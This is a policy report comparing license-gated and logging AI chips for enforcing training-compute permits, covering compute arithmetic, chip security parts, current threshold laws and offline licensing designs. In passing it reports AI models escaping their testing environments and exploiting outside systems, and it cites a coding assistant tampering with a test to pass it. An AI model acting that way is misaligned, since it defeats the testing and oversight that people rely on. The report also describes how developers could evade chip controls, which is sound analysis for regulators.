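# Hardware license gates and after-the-fact logging for AI training permits

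## Compute thresholds, training permits and the two chip designs

Governments have begun to regulate the largest AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. A training run is the computation that produces or updates a model, usually spread over thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a legal duty begins. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25, and a 2023 US executive order set one of 10^26 before a later order revoked it. These rules rely largely on developers to report their computation accurately. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check the reported figures.

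Researchers have proposed two basic ways to put the check into the chips. A license gate stops or slows a chip that has no valid authorization. An activity log leaves the chip running and keeps a tamper-protected record for later inspection. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls the first "operating licenses" and the second a form of "verification". A chip license is a small signed file that sets how much work one chip may do. It is separate from a permit, which is a regulator's legal approval for a particular training run.

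### One run under both designs

Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations by the estimate of Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. That is nearly four times the European threshold and well short of the former American one. Suppose, for illustration, that a law required a permit above 10^25. (The European law does not. Above that line a developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but it need not wait for approval before training.)

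With gated chips, Meta would send the regulator its training plan. If the regulator approved it, someone would issue 16,384 licenses, one per chip, each good for about 2.3 × 10^21 operations plus a margin for restarts. The chips would do no useful work until the licenses arrived. A meter on each chip would count down its allowance during the run, and if training took longer than planned, Meta would have to request more before the meters reached zero. An inspector would have little to do afterward, because the chips could not have exceeded what the licenses allowed.

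With logging chips, Meta would need the same permit, but the chips would run without it. Each chip would record its work as it ran, perhaps including occasional fingerprints of the model. Afterward, an inspector would collect the signed records, add them up and compare the total with what Meta had declared. If Meta had trained without a permit, the model would already exist, and the regulator could respond only with fines, prosecution or an order to withdraw the model.

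Logs can still show a crossing fairly soon after it happens. If the chips worked at 40 percent of their peak rate, the run would last about 67 days and pass 10^25 on day 18. An inspector who read the logs every week would see the crossing with about six weeks of training left.

### Counting operations

Those day counts come from the standard formula for training computation:

training computation = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilization × time

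An H100 can perform close to 10^15 operations a second in the usual 16-bit number format. Chips achieve only part of that peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues put the share they achieve, called utilization, between 20 and 60 percent for language models. Assuming 40 percent, the middle of that range, 16,384 chips × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.8 million seconds (about 67 days) gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At 20 percent, the same total would take 134 days.

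A second method estimates compute from the model's size and training data. Processing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass that adjusts the parameters takes about four more, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Llama's 405 billion parameters, 3.8 × 10^25 operations corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues report a more careful calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 percent higher. They recommend that developers report both estimates, because a wide gap would point to an error or a false declaration.

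The chip designs rely on the hardware method, which needs no secret information about architecture or data. They inherit a weakness from it, because a threshold applies to a whole training run, while each meter counts the arithmetic on one chip and doesn't record its purpose. The same chip may train a model at one time and answer customers' questions at another. Somebody has to combine thousands of separate counts and decide which belong together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists combining such reports across many chips as an open problem.

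### Why regulators count computation, and the doubt about it

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest case for using training compute as the measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the code. It tracks cost (they put a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run at $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price), so the burden falls on firms that can bear it. And with a given algorithm, a developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold generally gets a weaker model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that large clusters are hard to hide and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

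Computation is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler argue that it correlates with a model's prediction error, the error with its capabilities, and the capabilities with risk, but each correlation is loose. The first ones have been getting weaker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training, the long first phase on bulk data, as its example of a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and the computation spent running a model have both grown in relative importance. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, because later tuning usually added around 1 percent. A year later Heim co-wrote the European study, which recommended counting by default all computation that directly updates the model's parameters. By then the Chinese developer DeepSeek had put roughly 20 percent of the computation for its R1 model into post-training.

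The problem of inference, the running of a finished model, is harder to fix by redefinition. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps 10^24 if it samples many answers or reasons at length. The numbers are illustrative, but a gate set at 10^25 would never engage on the second model. A regulator could meter inference too, since the chip counts all arithmetic alike, but ordinary service to customers would then require a license. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that inference took 44 percent of OpenAI's computing power, so the extension would be large.

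Thresholds are still useful as a first screen. Ansari accepts them in that role, and Heim and Koessler defend it. Heim and Koessler also argue that cruder measures should carry less burdensome and less final consequences. Taken at face value, this principle favors logs over license gates, because refusing to run is about the most final consequence a chip can impose. A supporter of gates could fairly reply that the threshold only determines who must request a permit, and that the regulator can decide the request on better evidence. Whether such evidence exists before training depends on what the law requires.

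### Notice, records and approval

Crossing a threshold can trigger any of three legal duties. Under a duty to notify, the developer tells the regulator and can continue training. European providers must do so within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that they will. Under a duty to keep records, the developer must keep the documents that support its compute estimate. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), these must cover how the developer made the estimate, whether by tracking chips or from the model's architecture. Only a duty to obtain approval prevents the developer from starting training until the regulator agrees.

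An activity log suits the first two duties, and under the third it provides evidence against a developer that violated it. A gate has a much smaller role under a notice regime. The regulator could release chip licenses automatically when it receives the notice, so the gate would only check that the developer had filed one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar arrangement without special chips, in which cloud providers confirm a developer's notice before granting access to a large cluster. It adds that this arrangement could grow into a licensing system.

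Approval also poses a timing problem. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer has only a rough parameter count and a great deal of uncertainty three to twelve months before training. It can make high-confidence estimates when it commits the chips, between a few days and two weeks before training begins. They recommend requiring notice at that point, which works well for a notice. But a regulator deciding whether to approve the run would have at most two weeks and no model to test, or would have to decide earlier using less reliable estimates. Delay is also expensive. At the $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim and Koessler assume, Meta's 16,384 chips would cost about $700,000 for each idle day.

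### The parts both designs share

Both chip designs rely mainly on digital signatures. A signature scheme uses a pair of numbers, a signing key and a public key. The owner of the signing key keeps it secret and uses it to sign files. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the file, but cannot produce a new signature. In a gated chip, the regulator or manufacturer signs the license, and the chip checks the signature using a public key stored in memory that the chip's owner cannot change. A logging chip signs its own records for an inspector to check.

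Secure boot protects the software that checks licenses and writes logs. When the chip powers up, it verifies the signature on its firmware, the low-level control program, and refuses to run firmware without a valid one. Apple's Secure Enclave does this in iPhones and MacBooks, as CNAS (2024) notes. Without secure boot, an owner could install firmware that ignored expired licenses or wrote false logs.

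Remote attestation lets someone off-site perform the check. The chip sends a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running, and the verifier compares this with the expected chip and software. Google already verifies chips in its own data centers in a similar way. The statement usually comes from a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter the code and data inside.

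Usage meters are further from ready. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power, but Nvidia built them for debugging and users can reset them. Users could not reset a secure meter. It might count operations or clock cycles, which are easier to protect but only a proxy for the arithmetic. Ansari judges that such metering still needs research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to build it and another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it.

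The meter also needs memory that nobody can roll back. Otherwise an operator could cut the power, restore an earlier state, and use the same license twice or erase log entries it wanted to hide. A monotonic counter, a stored number that can rise but never fall and that survives a shutdown, prevents this. It is awkward to build because permanent memory is slow and wears out, while the count grows by hundreds of trillions every second. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the value about once an hour, with a capacitor holding enough charge for a final save if the power fails. For a count that changes rarely, such as the number of licenses used, the chip could burn a tiny fuse at each step.

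Beyond these parts, a gate needs only a circuit that throttles the chip. The two designs therefore use similar hardware, and a chip built for one might need few changes to serve as the other. They differ most when a check cannot be completed. The gate normally fails closed and stops work, while the log fails open, which lets work continue but leaves a gap in the record for someone to explain.

### How hard the developer will resist

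How strong these protections must be depends on who is attacking them. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three contexts in their CNAS report. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and do not care who finds out, which might be the case for a government that had broken with an agreement.

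A developer that mostly obeys the law belongs in the first category, because it has premises to inspect, employees who may talk, and a business that a fraud finding would damage. It may not stay there, since a firm in a close race might decide that evasion is worth the risk. O'Gara and colleagues point out that covert evasion could bring large commercial advantages.

For the first context, modest hardware is probably enough. CNAS thinks tamper-evident chips, which show lasting traces of any interference, may be sufficient where inspectors can visit from time to time. Ansari would use the existing counters for domestic rules with cooperative providers, but rates them the weakest option against a determined attacker. At the other extreme, commercial security features typically do not withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a lab. The UN board collected expert estimates for verification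 between states, which range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. This is a problem for the gate because its advantage over a log is greatest against people who do not fear punishment, and they are also the most likely to break it.

### Four questions for any design

A chip with a license gate can stop a training run before it produces a model, whereas a chip that keeps a log deters violations or, at best, lets a regulator interrupt a run. How much this difference matters depends on the harm. O'Gara and colleagues set out the argument that preventive monitoring should be used only where the possible damage is so great that no later penalty would suffice, and that penalties are enough for other harms.

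The two designs also differ in the chip development, staff and waiting time they require, and in the secrets they expose. The gate is not worse in every respect, because a chip that enforces a rule internally reveals less to an inspector than one that must supply evidence. A developer worried about trade secrets might therefore prefer the gate.

The third question is whether a design may cause lockout, which means refusing work to a user who is entitled to do it. Lockout is likely in large clusters. If each chip had a one-in-100,000 chance of a false stop on any day, a cluster of 16,384 chips would have about 11 false stops in 67 days. Training can continue despite scattered stops. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, which reduced efficiency by an estimated 1 percent. A fault in the licensing service, however, could make every license lapse at once.

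Whoever can sign chip licenses can halt lawful work by refusing to sign, and a thief who copies the signing key can authorize forbidden runs. A thief with a key stolen from a logging chip can forge records, which is serious, but can't use it to switch the chips off.

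## What the threshold laws of 2023 to 2026 ask of developers

No American or European law now in force makes a developer wait for approval before training a model. The enacted laws require notices, published safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois adds a yearly outside audit. Most of the tougher proposals of 2026 would let officials shut down a model that customers are already using. A regulator that installed license gates today would have no permits to enforce and would have to decide for itself what a developer must show before training starts.

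### Laws that require reports

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the 10^26 threshold that several state laws later copied. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report actual and planned training above the threshold, their protections against theft, and their safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

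Ansari notes that the order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, with networking above 100 gigabits a second. Such a cluster would hold about 100,000 H100 chips, six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. At 40 percent utilization, it could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order proved that governments can administer compute reporting, although nobody learned how accurately a company with something to hide would report.

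The EU AI Act sets its main threshold ten times lower, and the European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. According to the Act's preamble, developers can give notice early because they reserve their computing well in advance and so know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026).

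The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, or SB 53, defines a large developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. They must also publish a report on each new model by the day of release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch".

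New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its first version was stricter, but according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS, the final text adopted California's thresholds for computation and revenue. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

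Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires independent auditors to examine developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). CSIS found that legislators in California and New York had considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped it.

CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the European threshold covered about six times as many models as the American one. These are outside estimates, however, and models are hard to count when their developers publish little about training them.

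The US federal government has relied on promises. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to apply.

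| Instrument | Threshold and coverage | When the duties fall | Approval before training? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data; companies training or planning to train | Before and during training | No | None in the order; the Defense Production Act allows a $10,000 fine or a year in prison for withholding information |
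| EU AI Act | 10^25, or designation by the Commission; providers of models in Europe | Notice within two weeks of crossing or of knowing that the model will cross; safety duties before and after release | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26; main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Published framework at all times; model report by release; incident reports | No | $1 million per violation |
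| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 and revenue above $500 million | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | Companies that agreed to it | Auditors by December 31, 2026; standards by January 31, 2027 | No | None, because it is voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | More than $100 million of computing; at least $500 million in revenue from the technology | After release | No | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order |

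### Proposals that would stop a model

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House in July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

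The bill does little about training, because it applies to companies that offer a model to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous year, and a model still in training has no customers. Read literally, the bill might exempt even a newly released model until it had a year of revenue, although the Secretary could change the definitions by rule. The threshold would also be hard for a chip to apply because it is set in dollars. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and if prices halved it would buy twice as many. Somebody would have to keep converting the legal limit into a number of operations that a meter could use.

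California has moved in the same direction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, he revived parts of it in an executive order (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order required state agencies to recommend shutdown mechanisms and independent oversight by November 16, but it put no new duties on developers.

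The proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include mandatory state standards and independent testing during training as well as before release. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successors. According to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch* (2026), developers would also have to report incidents within 48 hours and disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. None of this is law, and state legislators do not return to work until December 7.

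A cap on self-improvement would be hard to enforce with a chip license alone, because an AI agent writing code for a new training method performs the same arithmetic as one writing code for a bank. The regulator would have to rely on the company's account of which jobs counted toward the cap, then check it against logs and staff interviews.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would go much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The pause is the clearest use for a license gate, since the regulator could stop issuing licenses for large runs. The ban on traits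 would be harder to enforce this way, because a developer may not find out which traits a model has until it has trained it.

### What a gate could check under current law

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, came closer than any enacted law to setting conditions on the start of training. The bill would have required developers to complete certain steps before they began to train a covered model, including writing a safety protocol and building the ability to carry out a full shutdown. A gate could have checked that the developer had filed the protocol, but the bill did not require an official to approve the run.

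The EU AI Act allows a developer to start training before its notice is due, so a gate that blocked training until the developer gave notice would be stricter than the law. In California, a gate could check that a developer had published its safety framework, but anyone can check that on the company's website. California also requires a report on each new model, but not until release.

The Commission can also designate a smaller model that turns out to be more capable than its computation would suggest. By then the training is over, and a gate couldn't have blocked the run for lack of a permit because nobody knew it would need one.

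For a gate to have a larger role, a legislature would have to create a permit and specify what evidence a developer must supply, how quickly the regulator must answer and on what grounds it may refuse. It would also have to revise the threshold from time to time. Ansari reports that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, which is a tenfold increase in 20 months. Chips stay in service longer than that, so the limit should be in the license file, where the regulator can change it, rather than in the circuitry. None of the laws and bills described here requires a gate in the chips, and the Chip Security Act, a separate bill, concerns the location of exported chips.

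### When later training crosses the threshold

California's threshold covers the original training run and all later training the developer applies to the same model. Later training includes fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with more data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. New York follows the same approach. The EU also counts cumulatively, and according to the preamble to its AI Act, the total includes computation the developer uses to generate artificial training data.

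A developer can therefore cross the threshold months after a run that stayed below it. If the original run used B operations and later training adds a fraction f of that amount, the model crosses a threshold T when

B × (1 + f) > T, or f > T/B − 1

A model whose original training run used 9 × 10^25 operations would cross a threshold of 10^26 if later training added more than 11 percent. At the 1 percent that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, it would stay below the threshold. At DeepSeek's ratio for R1 (later training was a fifth of the total, or 25 percent of the original run), the total would reach 1.125 × 10^26, and any original run above 8 × 10^25 would cross the threshold.

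On a cluster like Meta's, again at 40 percent utilization, the original run would take 159 days. The later training would take another 40, and the model would cross 10^26 operations on the 18th of those days. If the developer had not expected to need a permit and had ordinary chip licenses for a total of 10^26 operations, its chips would stop that day and sit idle until it got a permit. The regulator would at least have a model to test by then, but the developer would already have done nearly nine-tenths of the training.

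The regulator could avoid the stoppage by licensing more operations at the start than the original run needs. If that run took 9 × 10^25 operations, the regulator would have to authorize 1.125 × 10^26 to leave room for 25 percent more training. A developer that did no further training would have 2.25 × 10^25 operations left, more than twice the European threshold and enough to train another regulated model.

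A developer may also train the model further a year later, on other chips whose meters have no record of the original run. The licensing authority would have to keep a running total for each model and find out which model every new run started from. It could not check the developer's answer using per-chip allowances, but it might be able to using logs that include fingerprints of the model.

If a second company does the later training, it is unclear who is responsible. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases it, and another adds 2 × 10^25. The model is now above California's threshold. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model, and neither company has done so, so on that reading neither has any duties. If the first company's operations instead count toward the second company's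 total, a fairly modest project could bring the second company under the law.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or 22 days on Meta's cluster.

Cumulative counting works tolerably well with a duty to notify, because a developer that unexpectedly crosses the threshold can still give notice afterward, but it works badly with advance approval. If legislators want both cumulative counting and advance approval, they will need a rule for runs that grow, such as a grace period in which training continues while the regulator considers an amended permit.

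### The case for licensing training

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), an analyst at the research organization RAND, argues for requiring licenses at one or more of three stages: the data center, the training run and the release of the model. Microsoft, for example, would need a license for the data centers it provides to OpenAI. OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith argues that some harms may be so severe that liability after the fact is inadequate. Rules that begin at release also come too late for some dangers, since a rival state could steal an unreleased model from a poorly protected data center.

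Events in 2026 have strengthened this argument. The Governor of California cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. A model under test may do damage before any customer can use it, and a law that applies only from release would not prevent that. A training permit could require secure facilities and regular testing during the run.

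Smith also gives reasons for caution. Most of the relevant expertise is in industry and universities, so a licensing agency might not understand what it was approving. Methods for testing for dangerous abilities were immature in 2024, and developers kept finding new abilities after release. Complicated rules could also entrench a few powerful companies. A large company could work on other projects while it waited for a permit, but a start-up with one rented cluster might run out of money.

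Newsom vetoed SB 1047 over a further concern, that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could create a "false sense of security" (veto message, quoted by CSIS). He warned that smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. This objection matters more for licensing than for reporting, because licensing places a heavier burden on developers.

Under one of Smith's alternatives, a government could require a license only for release, and grant it only if the developer had trained the model safely. The developer could start training whenever it liked, but could not sell the model without reliable training records. This would make activity logs much more powerful, because a company that trains models to sell them would have a strong reason to keep good ones. The license would do less to prevent theft during training or to constrain a company that wanted the model only for its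 own use. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

### Vague triggers and official discretion

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), published in the legal magazine Lawfare in October, cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. The article criticizes proposals for AI kill switches for leaving it "dangerously unclear" who would use the power, what they would shut off and when they would be justified.

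The AI Kill Switch Act is reasonably clear about who decides on a response, but much less clear about when they can act. One precisely defined trigger is unintended behavior by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding assistant that tampers with a test to pass it might fit that description. The bill requires a proportionate response, so an official could not easily justify a full shutdown in such a case, but would still make the first judgment.

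The bill also excludes events during structured testing. It defines one form of such testing, red-teaming, as work in a controlled environment, so the exemption might not cover an attack on another company by a model that broke out of a test, though lawyers could argue it either way. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of its testing environment the week before.

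An order can also stop more than officials intended. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality at that scale, so it shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for when to use it. A supporter of licensing could argue from the same episode that, if officials will stop models anyway, a statute with stated grounds and deadlines would restrain them better than an improvised use of export law.

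Scope is harder to decide when regulators act on chips. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that officials could disconnect anything from one chip to a whole data center, and that broader measures do more collateral damage. An official needs to know where the incident is coming from and which measure would stop it with the least disruption. Withholding chip licenses from a shared cluster would stop the suspect model along with everyone else's work on the same machines.

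A simple gate would also conflict with American administrative law. Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, a business that applies on time to renew a license for a continuing activity generally keeps the license until the agency decides. A chip that fails closed would stop even if the agency caused the delay. Unless Congress provided otherwise, a federal licensing service would probably have to issue automatic extensions while an application was pending. The Act also normally requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to correct the problem before revoking a license, with exceptions for willful violations and for public health and safety.

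Developers might also claim that a permit restricts speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled against export licensing for encryption source code, partly because it gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. The speech argument would probably be weaker against a permit for training than against one for release, because a company training a model has not yet published it.

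## Offline licensing: chips that stop without a signed license

The most detailed designs for a license gate came from work on export controls, which they suit better than training permits. CNAS and RAND, two American research organizations, published the idea ten days apart in January 2024. CNAS proposed a security module on every data-center AI chip that would keep the chip from operating unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current license. Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND proposed a similar mechanism in a working paper on export-controlled chips, whose abstract appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. The mechanism is usually called offline licensing because the chip checks the license itself and needs no connection to a server.

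As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, Kulp's team divided the mechanism into a license, a meter and a throttle. The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory transfers, traffic between chips, electricity, or clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work). Heavy traffic between chips suggests a job running across a cluster, which could be either training a model or using a large one. Clock cycles show little beyond how long the chip has been in use.

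Disabling smuggled chips is easier than licensing training, because a smuggled chip has no lawful use and can stop whatever its owner is doing with it. A domestic developer's chips mostly do lawful work, and only a very large training run would need a permit. CNAS gives two examples of when to withhold a license: when the owner obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement, and when the user refuses to take part in a verification process that the law requires. Withholding licenses in the second case could also help enforce training rules, but only as a backup to a log or an inspection.

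### Petrie's firmware design

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version that chipmakers could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips already sold. It was meant to cause approved owners little trouble, be hard for anyone else to get around, be ready within a year and be easy to replace later with something stronger.

Each signed license has three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID number of the one chip that can use it, and its own serial number.

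After secure boot, the firmware looks for a license in the chip's permanent memory and checks four things. The identity number must match the chip's own, which prevents one license from unlocking thousands of chips. The serial number must be higher than that of any license the chip has already used. The allowance must be a reasonable number (not negative, for instance). The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. If no license passes, the chip displays an error message, prompts for a license and does no computing.

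If a license passes, the chip records the serial number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, then adds the allowance to its meter. The chip works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and looks for another license. An owner can store several licenses in advance so that work continues from one to the next.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they most closely measure how long a chip has been in use, which is simple to regulate. A chip may have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering.

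### A run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^26 operations on H100 chips. (The H100 dates from 2023 but is still in demand. CNAS (2026) reported that it costs more to rent now than it did several years ago.) At 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent utilization, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

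A cluster of 29,000 chips would finish the training run in 100 days. The example license in Petrie's paper allows 10^15 clock cycles, which an H100 running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about 6.8 days. The full run of 2.9 million chip-days would therefore need roughly 425,000 licenses. Each chip would use 14 licenses and most of a fifteenth, and the licensing service would have to issue a new one about every 20 seconds.

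At 40 percent utilization, one license covers about 2.4 × 10^20 operations. But the meter counts cycles and does not measure utilization, so a run of 10^26 operations would take 850,000 licenses at 20 percent utilization and 283,000 at 60 percent. To be certain that a developer stayed below 10^26, a regulator would have to assume that the chips ran at their peak rate and issue no more than 170,000 licenses. A developer running at 40 percent would then have to stop at 4 × 10^25. Even that limit assumes 16-bit arithmetic, and an H100 can do about twice as many operations per cycle in an 8-bit format.

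### How ordinary licenses could cover an unapproved run

A better meter would fix the counting problem but would not identify the job a chip was running. Petrie's design uses licenses to switch chips on or off and cannot recognize a training run. Petrie expected the firmware to be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limiter on cryptocurrency mining because it would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

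A company using 100,000 H100s to answer customers' questions would need almost 1.5 million licenses over 100 days. If it moved 29,000 of the chips to an unapproved training run for that period, the run would use 425,000 of those licenses. The chips would accept every license, and the regulator would see the usual number of renewals at the usual times.

A lower limit on each chip would not help much, since the company could spread the run across all 100,000 chips and finish in 29 days, using four or five licenses per chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to hardware caps in general, that a developer could split a large run into parts that each stay under the cap. A customer could also rent chips from several cloud companies, each with licenses for its own machines.

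The regulator could instead limit the company's total. But if it issued only 425,000 licenses every 100 days, the company's 100,000 chips would use them up in 29 days and its customers would lose service. Any total large enough for the ordinary work would also be enough for the unapproved run. The limit is safe only for small owners. A company with 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations, but a regulator could work that out from sales records without putting a gate in the chips.

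### What a permit for a run would need

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, separates control of a chip from control of a training run. One mechanism is a co-processor on each chip that needs a signed certificate to keep working. Another, multiparty control, would require several parties to sign before a frontier training run could begin. Ansari found no prototype of multiparty control and rated it speculative. Multiparty control would also need a way to detect the start of a frontier run.

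One approach links the chips' counts. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a proposal in which a secure processor beside each chip records how much computation went into each intermediate result and passes that figure to the next processor in a "receipt" attached to the result. By following the receipts back to the model's random starting point, an inspector could add up all the computation behind a finished model. This would give the regulator the quantity that the threshold laws use, but the proposal requires secure hardware that does not yet exist.

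A cruder approach is to limit how many chips can exchange data quickly, so that nobody can assemble a large enough cluster without permission. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that this will work for long, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth that large runs used to need. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, but the trend makes network limits less likely to work.

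Another possibility is to recognize training by its pattern of power use, memory traffic and arithmetic. According to Ansari, classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested them against developers who disguise their work. Even with honest users, 95 percent may be too low for a gate. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are training runs, and the classifier is 95 percent accurate on both kinds. It would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 other jobs. Someone could resolve each false alarm in a log with a phone call, but a gate would cause 49 customers to lose their work.

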